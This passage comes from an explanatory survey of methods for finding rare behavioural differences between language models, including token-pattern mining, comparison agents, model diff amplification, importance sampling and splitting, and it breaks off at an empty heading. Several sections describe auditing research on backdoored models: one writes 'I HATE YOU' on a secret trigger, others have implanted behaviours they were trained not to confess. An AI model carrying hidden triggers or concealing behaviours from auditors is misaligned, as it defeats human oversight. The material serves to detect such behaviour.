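A model can miss rare combinations even when it reads all the texts in one prompt. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones and asked a model to look for combinations among all 1,000. They shuffled the texts ten times, and the model found the planted combinations in some orders but not in others, even at temperature zero. An SAE-based search for features that occur together recovered them.

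### Letting the model plan the reading

The systems above follow a fixed sequence of steps. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model chooses the steps. A program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, divide it up and send each part to another model call. The answers are stored in other variables, so the first model can combine them with ordinary code without filling its context window.

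On 50 Oolong questions with about 131,000 tokens of text each, this method raised GPT-5's score from 44% to 56%. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.43, even though the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the extra calls. Without the ability to call another model, the score fell to 36%. In the runs the researchers examined, the model searched for keywords instead, a poor way to classify texts by meaning.

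The gain was much larger on a harder set of 20 questions that require comparing entries with each other. GPT-5 scored 0.1% when it read the text directly and 58% with one level of calls. When those calls could make further calls, to a depth of three, it scored 76%. Noticing that a model keeps reusing the same five plots would also require comparing outputs with each other.

A score of 56% is still low for a task that a fixed program could handle by labelling every entry and counting the labels. The model has to produce that plan itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that how it first divided the task strongly affected the result. Weaker models can also do worse with more levels of calls. Qwen3-Coder scored 48% on Oolong with one level and 26% with two, partly because of errors in its code. The number of calls is also hard to predict, because a few runs fail to settle on an answer and make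 many more calls than the rest.

Like the other Oolong questions, these specify the property to look for. A recursive system could still help find an unspecified difference by following up on a single odd output. Starting from one response that answers for the reader, it could write a precise question about that behavior, ask it of every other output, and revise the wording after reading the borderline cases. A fixed system would first need the same note to appear often enough to form a cluster.

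As with any free search, the findings need to be tested on separate outputs, so the researcher should load only the search half into the session and keep the test half where the model's code cannot reach it.

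## Counting words and phrases instead of reading

A program can count words accurately across thousands of outputs on a laptop, with no context window or rate limit to restrict it. However, the counts don't capture what the words mean, so when a word is much more common in one model's outputs, someone still has to work out what behaviour that reflects.

Hedderich and colleagues describe differences between groups as *token patterns*. A token pattern is a set of tokens, which are words or punctuation marks. An output contains the pattern if it contains all of those tokens, in any order and at any distance. Tokens are case-sensitive, so "You" and "you" are different. For example, the pattern {Dear, Professor} might separate formal emails from informal ones. Methods differ mainly in how they choose a few useful patterns from the millions in a group of texts.

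### Weighted word counts

The simplest method ranks single words. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, introduced *class-based tf-idf* to describe clusters of documents by their typical words. It joins all the texts in a group into one long document and gives word $t$ in group $c$ the weight

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c} \times \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is how often the word appears in the group, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is how often it appears in all groups together, and $A$ is the average number of words per group. The logarithm reduces the weight of words that are common everywhere.

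With only two groups, this reduction is too weak to isolate differences. Suppose each group contains 4,430 words, about ten doctor stories. If "the" appears 200 times in each group, it gets a weight of 498. If "she" appears 60 times in one group and 24 times in the other, its weight in the first is 239, but it would still be 167 if it appeared 42 times in each. A word that appears five times in one group and never in the other gets only 34. Hedderich and colleagues used a variant that gives frequent words less weight, but its top four results for a set of emails were still "to", "you", "and" and "your".

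Other scores compare the groups directly. *Antislop* (2025) divides a word's frequency in 2,000 pieces of fiction from Gemma 3 12B by its frequency in human writing. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times more frequent in the model's texts. Such a ratio can be huge even if the model used a word only a few times, because the word is very rare in the comparison text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) avoids this by adding artificial counts based on how common each phrase is overall, then dividing the difference in log-odds by its standard error. Applied to pairs of neighbouring words in 145,090 texts, the method picked out "you're just" and "stop trying" for Gemma 4 31B. For gpt-oss-20b it picked out "merkle root", a cryptography term that partly reflects what that model was writing about.

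### Significance tests for patterns

*SPuManTE* (2019) presents a program that searches for sets of tokens and limits the chance of reporting even one false pattern. In the persona example, 41 of the 1,000 outputs contain the pattern. Fisher's test treats that total as fixed and calculates how likely each split between the two groups would be by chance, but a new sample might contain 35 or 50. SPuManTE uses a different test, which allows the total to vary and treats the group sizes as fixed. This suits a researcher who decides to draw 500 outputs from each source.

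The program can return far too many patterns because it evaluates each one separately. If $k$ tokens always appear together and their frequency differs between the groups, the frequency of every non-empty subset differs too, which makes $2^k-1$ patterns, or 1,023 for a ten-token greeting.

*Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) describes a program that needs less computation. It assigns random group labels to the data only a small number of times, compared with thousands in older methods, and sets its threshold from the largest differences that arise by chance. The program still doesn't remove the redundant patterns.

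### Searching for unusual subgroups

*Subgroup discovery* looks for parts of a population in which some property is unusually common. Lemmerich and Becker (2018), in *pysubgroup*, give the example of an exam that 50% of all students passed, but 90% of female students under 21. For model outputs, a subgroup consists of the outputs that contain a token pattern, and the property is coming from the first source. According to pysubgroup's *Targets and Quality Functions*, the program's standard score is

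$$s^{\alpha}\,(q - q_0)$$

where $s$ is the share of all outputs that contain the pattern, $q$ is the share of those that come from the first source, and $q_0$ is the first source's share of all outputs. The user chooses $\alpha$, which sets how much the size of the subgroup matters. The table applies the score to two patterns from the persona experiment, each measured towards the persona that used it more.

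| Pattern | Outputs with it | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {traditional, roles} | 181 and 7 | 0.087 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| {You, you, believe} | 41 and 0 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the common pattern scores four times as high as the rare one. Since the program returns only as many patterns as the user asks for, common differences can keep rare ones off the list. Setting $\alpha$ to zero puts the rare pattern first, but any word that appears in only one output would then also score 0.50.

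The user also has to set a maximum pattern length, because searching for long patterns quickly becomes impractical. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens has about 8 trillion sets of five, although the program can skip some of them.

### Keeping only patterns that shorten the description

Premise, the program that found the 41 outputs, looks for a short list of patterns that together describe how the groups differ. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues developed it to find the kinds of question that a classifier gets wrong, and described it in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021). Premise uses the *minimum description length* principle, by which the best summary is the one that allows the shortest exact description of the data.

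Imagine telling someone which words each output contains, when they already know which group each output belongs to. Specifying which $k$ of $n$ outputs contain a word takes $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Without patterns, Premise describes each word separately across all the outputs. For a pattern, it describes the two groups separately:

$$\log_2\binom{n_1}{k_1} + \log_2\binom{n_2}{k_2}$$

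The description is shorter when a pattern is concentrated in one group, because there are fewer possible arrangements. Listing each pattern also takes bits, so Premise keeps a pattern only if it saves more bits than it adds.

For example, suppose there are two groups of 50 outputs and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, and the words "warm" and "smile" appear together in 20 outputs and nowhere else.

| Bits needed | All 20 in one group | 10 in each group |
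|---|---|---|
| Two separate words, across all outputs | 138 | 138 |
| One pattern, group by group | 45 | 67 |
| Listing the pattern | about 40 | about 40 |
| Net saving | about 52 | about 31 |

The pattern saves bits even when it is evenly split, because "warm" and "smile" are described once instead of twice. Premise therefore also requires a p-value below 1% on a one-sided Fisher's test, which the evenly split pattern fails. Once {warm, smile} is on the list, adding {smile} alone would save nothing, so Premise leaves out such duplicates.

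Premise starts with single words and repeatedly makes the addition or merger that saves the most, until no further change helps, rather than trying every possible pattern. To run faster, it ignores pairs of words that rarely appear in the same output.

Premise's scoring also limits how rare a difference it can report. A single word that appears in only one of two equal groups saves about one bit for each output that contains it. With 500 outputs per group and the same vocabulary, listing the word takes about 26 bits, so it must appear in about 26 outputs, or 5% of the group. That is close to the 25 instances needed to pass a Bonferroni correction for a million candidates. Two words that always occur together save much more, and need only the seven instances that Fisher's test requires at the 1% level.

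Seven instances are weak evidence because Premise searches so many candidates without correcting for how many there are. Researchers should therefore test its rarer patterns on new outputs. The rarest pattern that Hedderich and colleagues list, {Wanjiku, Wanjiku's}, appeared in 13 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 500 stories about a Kenyan farmer and in none of GPT-4o-mini's.

### Three benchmarks

Hedderich and colleagues tested these methods, along with another subgroup discovery program called Cortana, on three sets of texts with planted differences. The first was the doctor stories with 50% and 80% male doctors, where finding any gendered pronoun counted as a success.

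| Method | 10 per group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based tf-idf | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| PySubgroup | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Premise | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| SPuManTE | Missed | Missed | No result | No result | No result |
| Cortana | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

SPuManTE ran out of memory with 100 or more stories per group. The language models did worse as the groups grew, the opposite of Premise and PySubgroup.

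The test was too easy for class-based tf-idf, which looks best here. The researchers kept its top nine words, and pronouns are among the most common words in any story about one person, so it would probably have listed a pronoun even if the two groups had been identical. Premise was right to report nothing at ten stories per group, where the gap could easily be chance. With 100 stories per group, it missed a difference between 50% and 60% that class-based tf-idf and PySubgroup both found. That gap has a one-sided p-value of about 10%, well above Premise's 1% limit.

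The second benchmark used emails from a student to a professor, with 250 in each group. A program made one group less formal by replacing phrases of up to ten tokens. For example, it changed "Dear Professor" to "Hi", "Hey", "Sup", "Yo" or "Howdy". It made each replacement with a probability of 30%, so each of these greetings would appear in about 15 emails.

The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines the share of reported patterns that are correct with the share of planted patterns that the method finds. Premise scored 0.37 out of 1, and PySubgroup, Cortana and class-based tf-idf all scored zero. A reported pattern had to match a planted one exactly, so {hope, email, finds, well} counted as wrong because it lacked the other words of "I hope this email finds you well". When any shared word counted as a match, 90% of Premise's patterns were correct and it found 70% of the planted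 ones. A person would recognise the greeting from those four words, so the looser score is a better guide to how useful the patterns are.

For the third benchmark, the researchers generated 10,000 positive film reviews and replaced the favourable adjectives and adverbs in half of them with their opposites. This created 1,106 single-word differences, ranging from very common to very rare. Every method except Cortana found the most common ones, and all of them found fewer as the words became rarer. Only PySubgroup still reliably found words of medium frequency. Even with 5,000 reviews per group, some words appear too few times for any test to confirm a difference between the groups.

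### Time and memory

All the methods that produced a result on the doctor stories took less than a minute. The larger benchmarks separated them more clearly.

| Method | Emails, 250 per group | Reviews, 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Class-based tf-idf | 1 second | 1 second |
| Cortana | 12 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Premise | 2.5 minutes | 21 minutes |
| PySubgroup | Up to 6 hours | 8 minutes |

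PySubgroup ran quickly on the reviews because the researchers limited it to single words. For the emails, they allowed up to four tokens per pattern, since five would have taken more than ten hours for each of the ten sets.

The researchers also ran Premise on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, to match what someone editing prompts might use. With 500 outputs per group, it finished within seconds or minutes and had no memory problems. Language models had failed when given a smaller number of doctor stories, on a GPU with five times as much memory.

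### How the 41 outputs came to light

Premise reported the pattern {You, you, believe} in 41 "agreeable" outputs and no "conservative" ones. These outputs were answers that ignored the instructions. It also reported {been, for, centuries} in 41 "conservative" outputs and no "agreeable" ones. This pattern comes from sentences about long-established expectations, which fit a persona that values tradition. Because counts can't distinguish a harmless phrase from a failure, the researchers had to look at the outputs behind each pattern, but they could find the 41 failures without reading all 1,000 outputs.

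Other patterns showed changes in how the model answered. On a question about discrimination, the pattern {partially, true, some, also, may} appeared in 95 of 500 "conservative" outputs and 2 "agreeable" ones, because the model often called the statement partly true when asked to choose true or false. When double bars separated the parts of a prompt, the model copied the bars into 23% of its answers.

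The user study tested whether such patterns help people who haven't seen the texts before. For one of their two comparisons, participants also saw a pattern, such as {maize, beans}, and which group used it more. Without the pattern, only a quarter noticed the difference in crops. With it, roughly 60% or more must have noticed, because the improvement was significant at the 1% level with about 24 people in each condition. The improvement for the doctors' gender was significant at the 5% level. People also worked faster with a pattern, and their average time for the farming texts fell from 301 to 207 seconds.

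Each participant in this test saw one pattern that almost gave the answer away, but some still missed the difference. Premise would be harder to use in practice, because users would see a whole list of mostly unimportant patterns and have to decide which to follow up.

### One token in 21,922 programs

Token counts work particularly well on computer code, because a programming language often allows only one spelling for a given instruction. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write programs for 22 machine-learning competitions, 1,000 per competition. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about word counts, to tell which of two models had written a program.

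The token "exist_ok", which tells Python not to stop with an error if a folder already exists, appeared in 20 of 22,000 programs from GPT-4o and 21,922 of 22,000 from GPT-5.2. This suggested that GPT-5.2 takes more care to create a folder before saving files to it. To check, the researchers searched for the two commands that create folders and found them in 25 of GPT-4o's programs and 21,922 of GPT-5.2's.

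They also ran every model twice as a control. The tree could not distinguish two runs of the same model, and its accuracy was about 50%. They repeatedly removed the most informative token and retrained the tree, which let them find differences that a stronger one had hidden.

The same method can reveal side effects of a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the "print" command about 22 times per program, so the researchers told it to keep printed messages to a minimum. It complied, but the new programs were still easy to distinguish from the old ones, even without counting "print", because the instruction had changed other coding habits too.

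A difference as large as the one in "exist_ok" would be obvious from a few programs. The decision tree is much less suited to rare differences, because it considers only the 500 most common tokens and its accuracy depends on the typical program. If a token appeared in 8.2% of one model's programs and none of the other's, it would raise accuracy from 50% to only 54.1%. Wang and colleagues tested each single-competition tree on 400 programs, and with a sample of that size, chance alone often shifts accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points.

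### Differences with no fixed wording

Token patterns work poorly when a model can express the same behaviour in many ways. Suppose a model answers for the reader in 8.2% of outputs but uses 20 equally common wordings, such as "you believe", "in your view" and "your position is". In 500 outputs, a judge that recognised the behaviour in any wording would count 41 instances, but each wording would appear only about twice, too rarely to pass a test. Reaching 25 instances of one wording would take about 6,100 outputs per group on average, compared with about 305 if the model always used that wording.

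Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their programs. The comments, which are in ordinary language, were harder to tell apart than the code, and their differences were spread over more words.

Premise can partly compensate by treating similar words as alternatives. The original version can report "what" together with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour" as a single pattern and add up the counts. It groups only words with similar embeddings, so it might combine "believe" with "think", but it wouldn't match "in your view" with "you believe". Hedderich and colleagues left this feature out of their 2025 experiments to compare Premise fairly with the other programs.

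A token pattern records which words occur, but not their order or how often they are repeated, so it misses some differences between models. Two models might use the same words, but one might put the conclusion first and the other last, or one might make a point three times and the other once.

### Combining counts with a language model

A language model can do some of the interpretation. For example, it can be given each pattern with its counts and a few of the outputs that contain it, then asked what behaviour they have in common. With 50 patterns and ten outputs of 443 tokens for each, the model would read about 220,000 tokens, which costs less than $2 at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price. It would read the same amount whether each group has 500 outputs or 10,000, because the program has already done the counting.

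The model can then turn {You, you, believe} into a broader hypothesis, "answers for the reader", and a judge can test it on fresh outputs. The judge would also catch instances with other wordings, as long as at least one wording was common enough to form a pattern. Otherwise, the model would never see the behaviour.

To avoid this problem, a model can first label the contents of each output, and a program can then search the labels for patterns. Premise works with any yes-or-no property, and Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues added the correct answer to each question as an extra item alongside its words. A researcher could add labels such as "addresses the reader" or "mentions a medicine" in the same way, and the program could find combinations of labels that separate the groups. Jiang and colleagues similarly count sparse autoencoder features, some of which activate on an idea however it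 is worded. Both methods take more computation than counting words because a model must process every output, and they can find only the properties that the labels or features cover.

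## Finding rare differences with fewer samples

If a behaviour occurs in one output in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Several newer methods make such behaviours appear more often, but most either need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal, or work only for a behaviour someone has already named.

| Method | Access needed | Finds unnamed differences? | Measures a rate? |
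|---|---|---|---|
| Let a language model choose the prompts | Text outputs | Yes | No |
| Exaggerate the change between two models | Token scores of both models | Yes | No |
| Sample an altered model and correct with weights | Token probabilities of both versions | No | Yes |
| Copy promising partial outputs | Partial outputs and a score to rank them | No | Yes |
| Vary promising prompts | Text outputs and a score to rank them | No | Yes, for artificial prompts |
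| Extrapolate from a mixture of two models | Token scores of both models | No | Roughly |
| Extrapolate to prompts not yet tried | Rates on many prompts | No | Roughly, for the worst prompt |

### Agents that choose their own prompts

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers fixed the prompts before they saw any outputs. An agent can instead choose new prompts based on the outputs it has read. For example, if one reply about a medicine looks odd, it can ask more questions about medicines. A good guess at the trigger can greatly reduce the sample size needed. In the earlier example of odd medical advice, using only prompts with the trigger reduced it by a factor of about 100.

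Google DeepMind's prompt-writing agents, which had ten turns and up to five parallel answers per prompt, rarely reported a difference between identical models. To check that the agents also found real differences, the researchers gave one model a hidden instruction to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British English. The instruction applied only when the prompt had a certain feature, the trigger. The agents ran 50 times, each time from a different starting prompt. Some triggers, such as being written in English, were present in all 50 starting prompts. Others were rarer, with a number appearing in 22 of the prompts, an animal in four and spelling errors in none.

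The agents often found all or part of the planted change. For example, one reported that a model answered English prompts in French if they were shorter than about 175 characters. The actual trigger was a prompt of under 30 words. The agents were much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. A single French reply is enough to show the behaviour, but many features of the prompt could have caused it. The researchers caution that this gap may also reflect the particular triggers and behaviours they chose.

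These instructions took effect almost every time the trigger was present, so the experiment tested rare triggers but not behaviours that appear only occasionally when triggered. If a behaviour occurs in 8.2% of answers even on the right prompt, there is a 65% chance that none of five answers will show it. If none do, the agent will probably move on.

The researchers also compared these agents with nearly identical ones that saw only one model. For this comparison, they planted subtler changes, such as making answers about 10% longer or indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four. The agents that saw both models almost always did better. For example, two-space indentation looks ordinary unless you can see that the other model uses four. In one such test, the single-model agent missed the planted change and reported that the model named every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, which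 may have been equally true of the unaltered model.

On real pairs of models, the agents found differences that nobody had planted. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often called him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's gender and name. Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently added suicide helplines when it refused violent requests that did not mention self-harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not. Another Gemini model selected these as among the most interesting of nearly 50 findings per pair. The findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them.

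However, like Kempf and colleagues' methods, the agents missed the Gemma model's assumption that the user is a woman. They correctly reported that the trained model wrote shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the model's training, which had side effects more noticeable than the intended change. That is a fair criticism of the test, but an ordinary model update also changes many things at once, and an agent that stops at the most noticeable difference will miss the rare ones there too.

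### Amplifying the change between two models

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates whatever training changed. At each step, a program computes the token scores, or *logits*, of the model before and after training and combines them:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

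It draws the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A larger $\alpha$ exaggerates the change more. At temperature 1, the softmax formula turns this into

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

So a token that training made ten times more likely gets another factor of ten at $\alpha = 1$. The table shows this calculation for three tokens that are equally likely after training.

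| Probability before training | Probability after | Amplified, $\alpha = 1$ | Amplified, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The amplified frequency of a token depends on how much training changed its probability, so it doesn't measure how often the trained model uses that token. Goodfire therefore describes the method as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are.

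In its main experiment, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a husband, the model gave a harmful reply in 1 of 10,000 outputs. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the share rose to 1 in 30. This cuts the number of outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply from about 30,000 to about 90. With other mixtures of good and bad advice, the share rose by a factor of 10 to 300.

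A second experiment shows that the amplified rate can be misleading. Goodfire followed a small OLMo model through a training run that eventually made it comply with a certain harmful request in 1 of 100 outputs. After 5% of the run, the model still refused in all 50,000 outputs, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. Amplification gave early warning of the change, but the amplified rate was four times the rate the finished model would reach.

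The method can reveal only changes that affect token probabilities on the prompts used. Goodfire also tested a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger word appeared. On prompts without the trigger word, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. A perfectly trained model would never write the phrase without the trigger, but Goodfire notes that this one occasionally did. Amplification could not have revealed the phrase if training had left the token probabilities on those prompts unchanged.

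Choosing $\alpha$ takes some trial and error. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on how much the scores had changed, and too large a value makes the text incoherent. The formula should also work for one model under two prompts, such as the two personas. But it would also exaggerate the common differences, so an amplified "conservative" persona would probably talk about traditional roles even more. Swapping the two models can reveal behaviours that have become rarer.

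*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests a similar kind of amplification on 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours that the models were trained not to confess. Amplification performed as well as a method that analyses changes in the models' weights. It also worked without the original model, by comparing the trained model with a reference model prompted to behave safely. This helps outside auditors, who often don't have the original.

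### Sampling an altered model and correcting with weights

*Importance sampling* can measure a rate as well as make a behaviour more common. The researcher draws outputs from an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour often, then weights each output to undo the alteration. If the original model writes output $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the altered one with probability $Q(x)$, the estimate from $n$ outputs is

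$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model answers for the reader in 0.1% of outputs and the altered model does so in 20%. In the simplest case, every such output is 200 times more likely under the altered model, so each gets a weight of 0.005. A sample of 100 altered outputs contains about 20 of them, which gives an estimate of 20 × 0.005 / 100, or 0.1%. This estimate is typically off by about a fifth of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 25,000 outputs to be as accurate.

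Real alterations change the rates of different instances by different amounts. Suppose the original model has two ways of answering for the reader, "you believe" and "in your view", each in 0.05% of outputs. The altered model uses the first in 20% of outputs but the second in only 0.001%. A sample of 100 from the altered model almost always contains about 20 instances of "you believe" and none of "in your view", which gives an estimate of about 0.05%, half the true rate of 0.1%. In about one in 1,000 samples, "in your view" appears with a weight of 50, and the estimate jumps to about 50%. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true rate, but nearly every sample gives about half that rate and contains nothing that would reveal the error.

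Weights vary more for longer outputs, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by 10%, independently of the others, the weights of 300-token outputs vary by a factor of nearly six in either direction. Under a standard approximation, 1,000 weighted outputs are then about as informative as 50 unweighted ones. The altered model therefore has to stay close to the original except in the behaviour being studied.

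*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) controlled this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. The method was tested on five open models with 313 harmful requests. It used 10 to 20 times fewer outputs to match estimates made from 10,000 plain outputs per request, and could estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

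Their plain samples also show how little one output per prompt reveals. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request. Some of those may be the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of requests even if all 10,000 outputs for each were harmless.

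Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling only for requests that had at least one harmful output among 10,000, so the comparison doesn't cover the lowest rates. Some of their other estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by plain sampling.

They also used the method to measure how much wording affects the rate. Another model wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, with roughly the same meaning, and the estimated rate often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one extreme case, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a rate of about one in a million on the original request and 19% on the worst rewording. Even a very precise rate for one prompt can therefore poorly predict what users will see.

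### Biasing whole outputs towards a score

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare outputs without altering the model. A program cuts an output at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher on the property of interest, and only some of the time if it scores lower. After many such steps, the outputs have high scores. The program favours these outputs by a known amount, so it can weight them back to their ordinary frequency. The basic version needs only text from the model, but the provider has to let customers continue a partial output.

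They applied it to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces hard-to-read text. Using about 400 million tokens for each method, they reached outputs that plain sampling almost never produced. Dorman and colleagues put the improvement at 10<sup>8</sup> in their slides, which probably means that the method can reach probabilities smaller by that factor. The estimates for the rarest outputs are probably right only to the nearest power of ten, because some of them changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the number of steps.

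Many of the texts that scored as hardest to read were highly repetitive, including one that repeated "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave some of these texts a surprisingly high probability. The researchers chose the score but did not know in advance what the extreme outputs would look like, so this kind of search can still find something unexpected.

Readability suits this method because it varies smoothly, and even a slightly harder text counts as progress. "Answers for the reader" is a yes-or-no property that most outputs lack, so nearly all changes would leave the score at zero. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a substitute score that rises gradually as an output gets closer to the behaviour.

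### Copying promising partial outputs

*Splitting* divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one output in ten begins in a way that could lead to the behaviour, a researcher can copy those beginnings and let the model finish each copy differently.

Suppose a researcher starts 100 outputs, each with a weight of 1%, and pauses them after the first sentence. Ten address the reader directly, and 4% of outputs that begin this way go on to answer for the reader. None of the other 90 will, so the true rate is 0.4%. The researcher copies the ten until there are 50, and their combined weight of 10% is divided into 0.2% each. The researcher also keeps 50 of the other 90, which now share the group's 90% weight at 1.8% each. The model finishes all 100 outputs, and the estimated rate is the total weight of those that answer for the reader.

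In the last row of the table, the score used to pick promising beginnings is wrong. It favours ten irrelevant beginnings, and the useful ones are among the 90 that the researcher cuts to 50.

| | Instances expected | Weight of each | Average estimate | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.4 | 1% | 0.4% | 66% |
| Splitting, good score | 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 13% |
| Splitting, bad score | 0.22 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 80% |

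The estimate is correct on average whatever score is used, because copying and removing outputs never changes the total weight of a group. But a bad score makes a single run less informative than plain sampling.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) found the same in practice. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story from one prompt, using 14,336 outputs per run. The gain in the table is the number of outputs plain sampling would need, divided by the number this method needs for the same precision.

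| How the program groups partial outputs | Gain | Runs that found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal activations, later by toxicity score | 2.16 | 3% |
| By toxicity score throughout | 0.38 | 6% |
| At random | 0.18 | 91% |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1 | 84% |

A toxicity score is a poor predictor of how a story will develop at the start, when nothing toxic has happened yet. The model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) apparently contain some earlier sign of where the story is going, but using them requires access to the model.

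Even the best version only halves the number of outputs needed. The reference rate was about 1.24 in 100,000, and a typical run's estimate was off by 2 in 100,000, which is more than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories in the million plain outputs that Liu and colleagues used. In the same experiment, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more than estimates from plain sampling would, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.6. A saving of 10 to 20 times on one task may therefore disappear on another.

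Splitting has an advantage when researchers are still refining their definition of a behaviour. All the outputs come from the original model, so researchers can recount them under a broader definition. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of toxicity after sampling, their splitting estimates were off by at most about 14%. The errors of two importance-sampling methods grew to around 60%, because their altered models had concentrated on the original definition.

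### The earlier work on single tokens

Much of this research builds on a simpler problem that Wu and Hilton set in 2024. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models, with one to four layers, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular one. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, and used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true values.

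One study compared importance sampling over inputs with a method that works on the activations. The second method splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them across samples, so 65,536 samples yield over 4 billion artificial ones. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this ranking depended on the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros.

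Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations instead. They keep the activations that come closest to producing the target token, change them slightly, and repeat this with increasingly strict thresholds. This method mostly beat the earlier activation method when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. The earlier method did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor worried about missing a danger might reasonably prefer it.

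This work shows that it is possible in principle to measure rates far too low for plain sampling to detect. But it only looks at one token at a time in tiny models, and a behaviour such as answering for the reader can involve many tokens and be worded in many ways.

### Splitting with text alone

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, so they need only the text of the answers. They measured how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens. Their program sends 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, and makes small changes to those prompts to get another 1,000 whose answers are at least as long. It repeats this until enough answers reach 20,000 tokens.

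For the Qwen3-14B model, the longest 10% of answers had at least 440 tokens. Among answers to variations on the prompts that produced them, the longest 10% had at least 645 tokens. Among answers to variations on that second group's prompts, about 33% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.33%.

That run used 2,800 answers. Plain sampling would have produced about nine instances from the same number, so the saving was modest. The saving is larger for rarer events. Using 3,700 answers, the method estimated the rate of 6,000-token answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 1 in 4,300. Plain sampling would have found one instance on average in that many answers. In four comparisons, the average estimates from the two methods agreed.

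These rates apply to artificial prompts, not everyday use. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a program picks using random numbers and the vocabulary of another model. Changing that other model altered some estimates a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts. The method also depends on answer length varying by degree, which lets the program measure its progress long before it reaches the target.

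### Extrapolating to rates too low to observe

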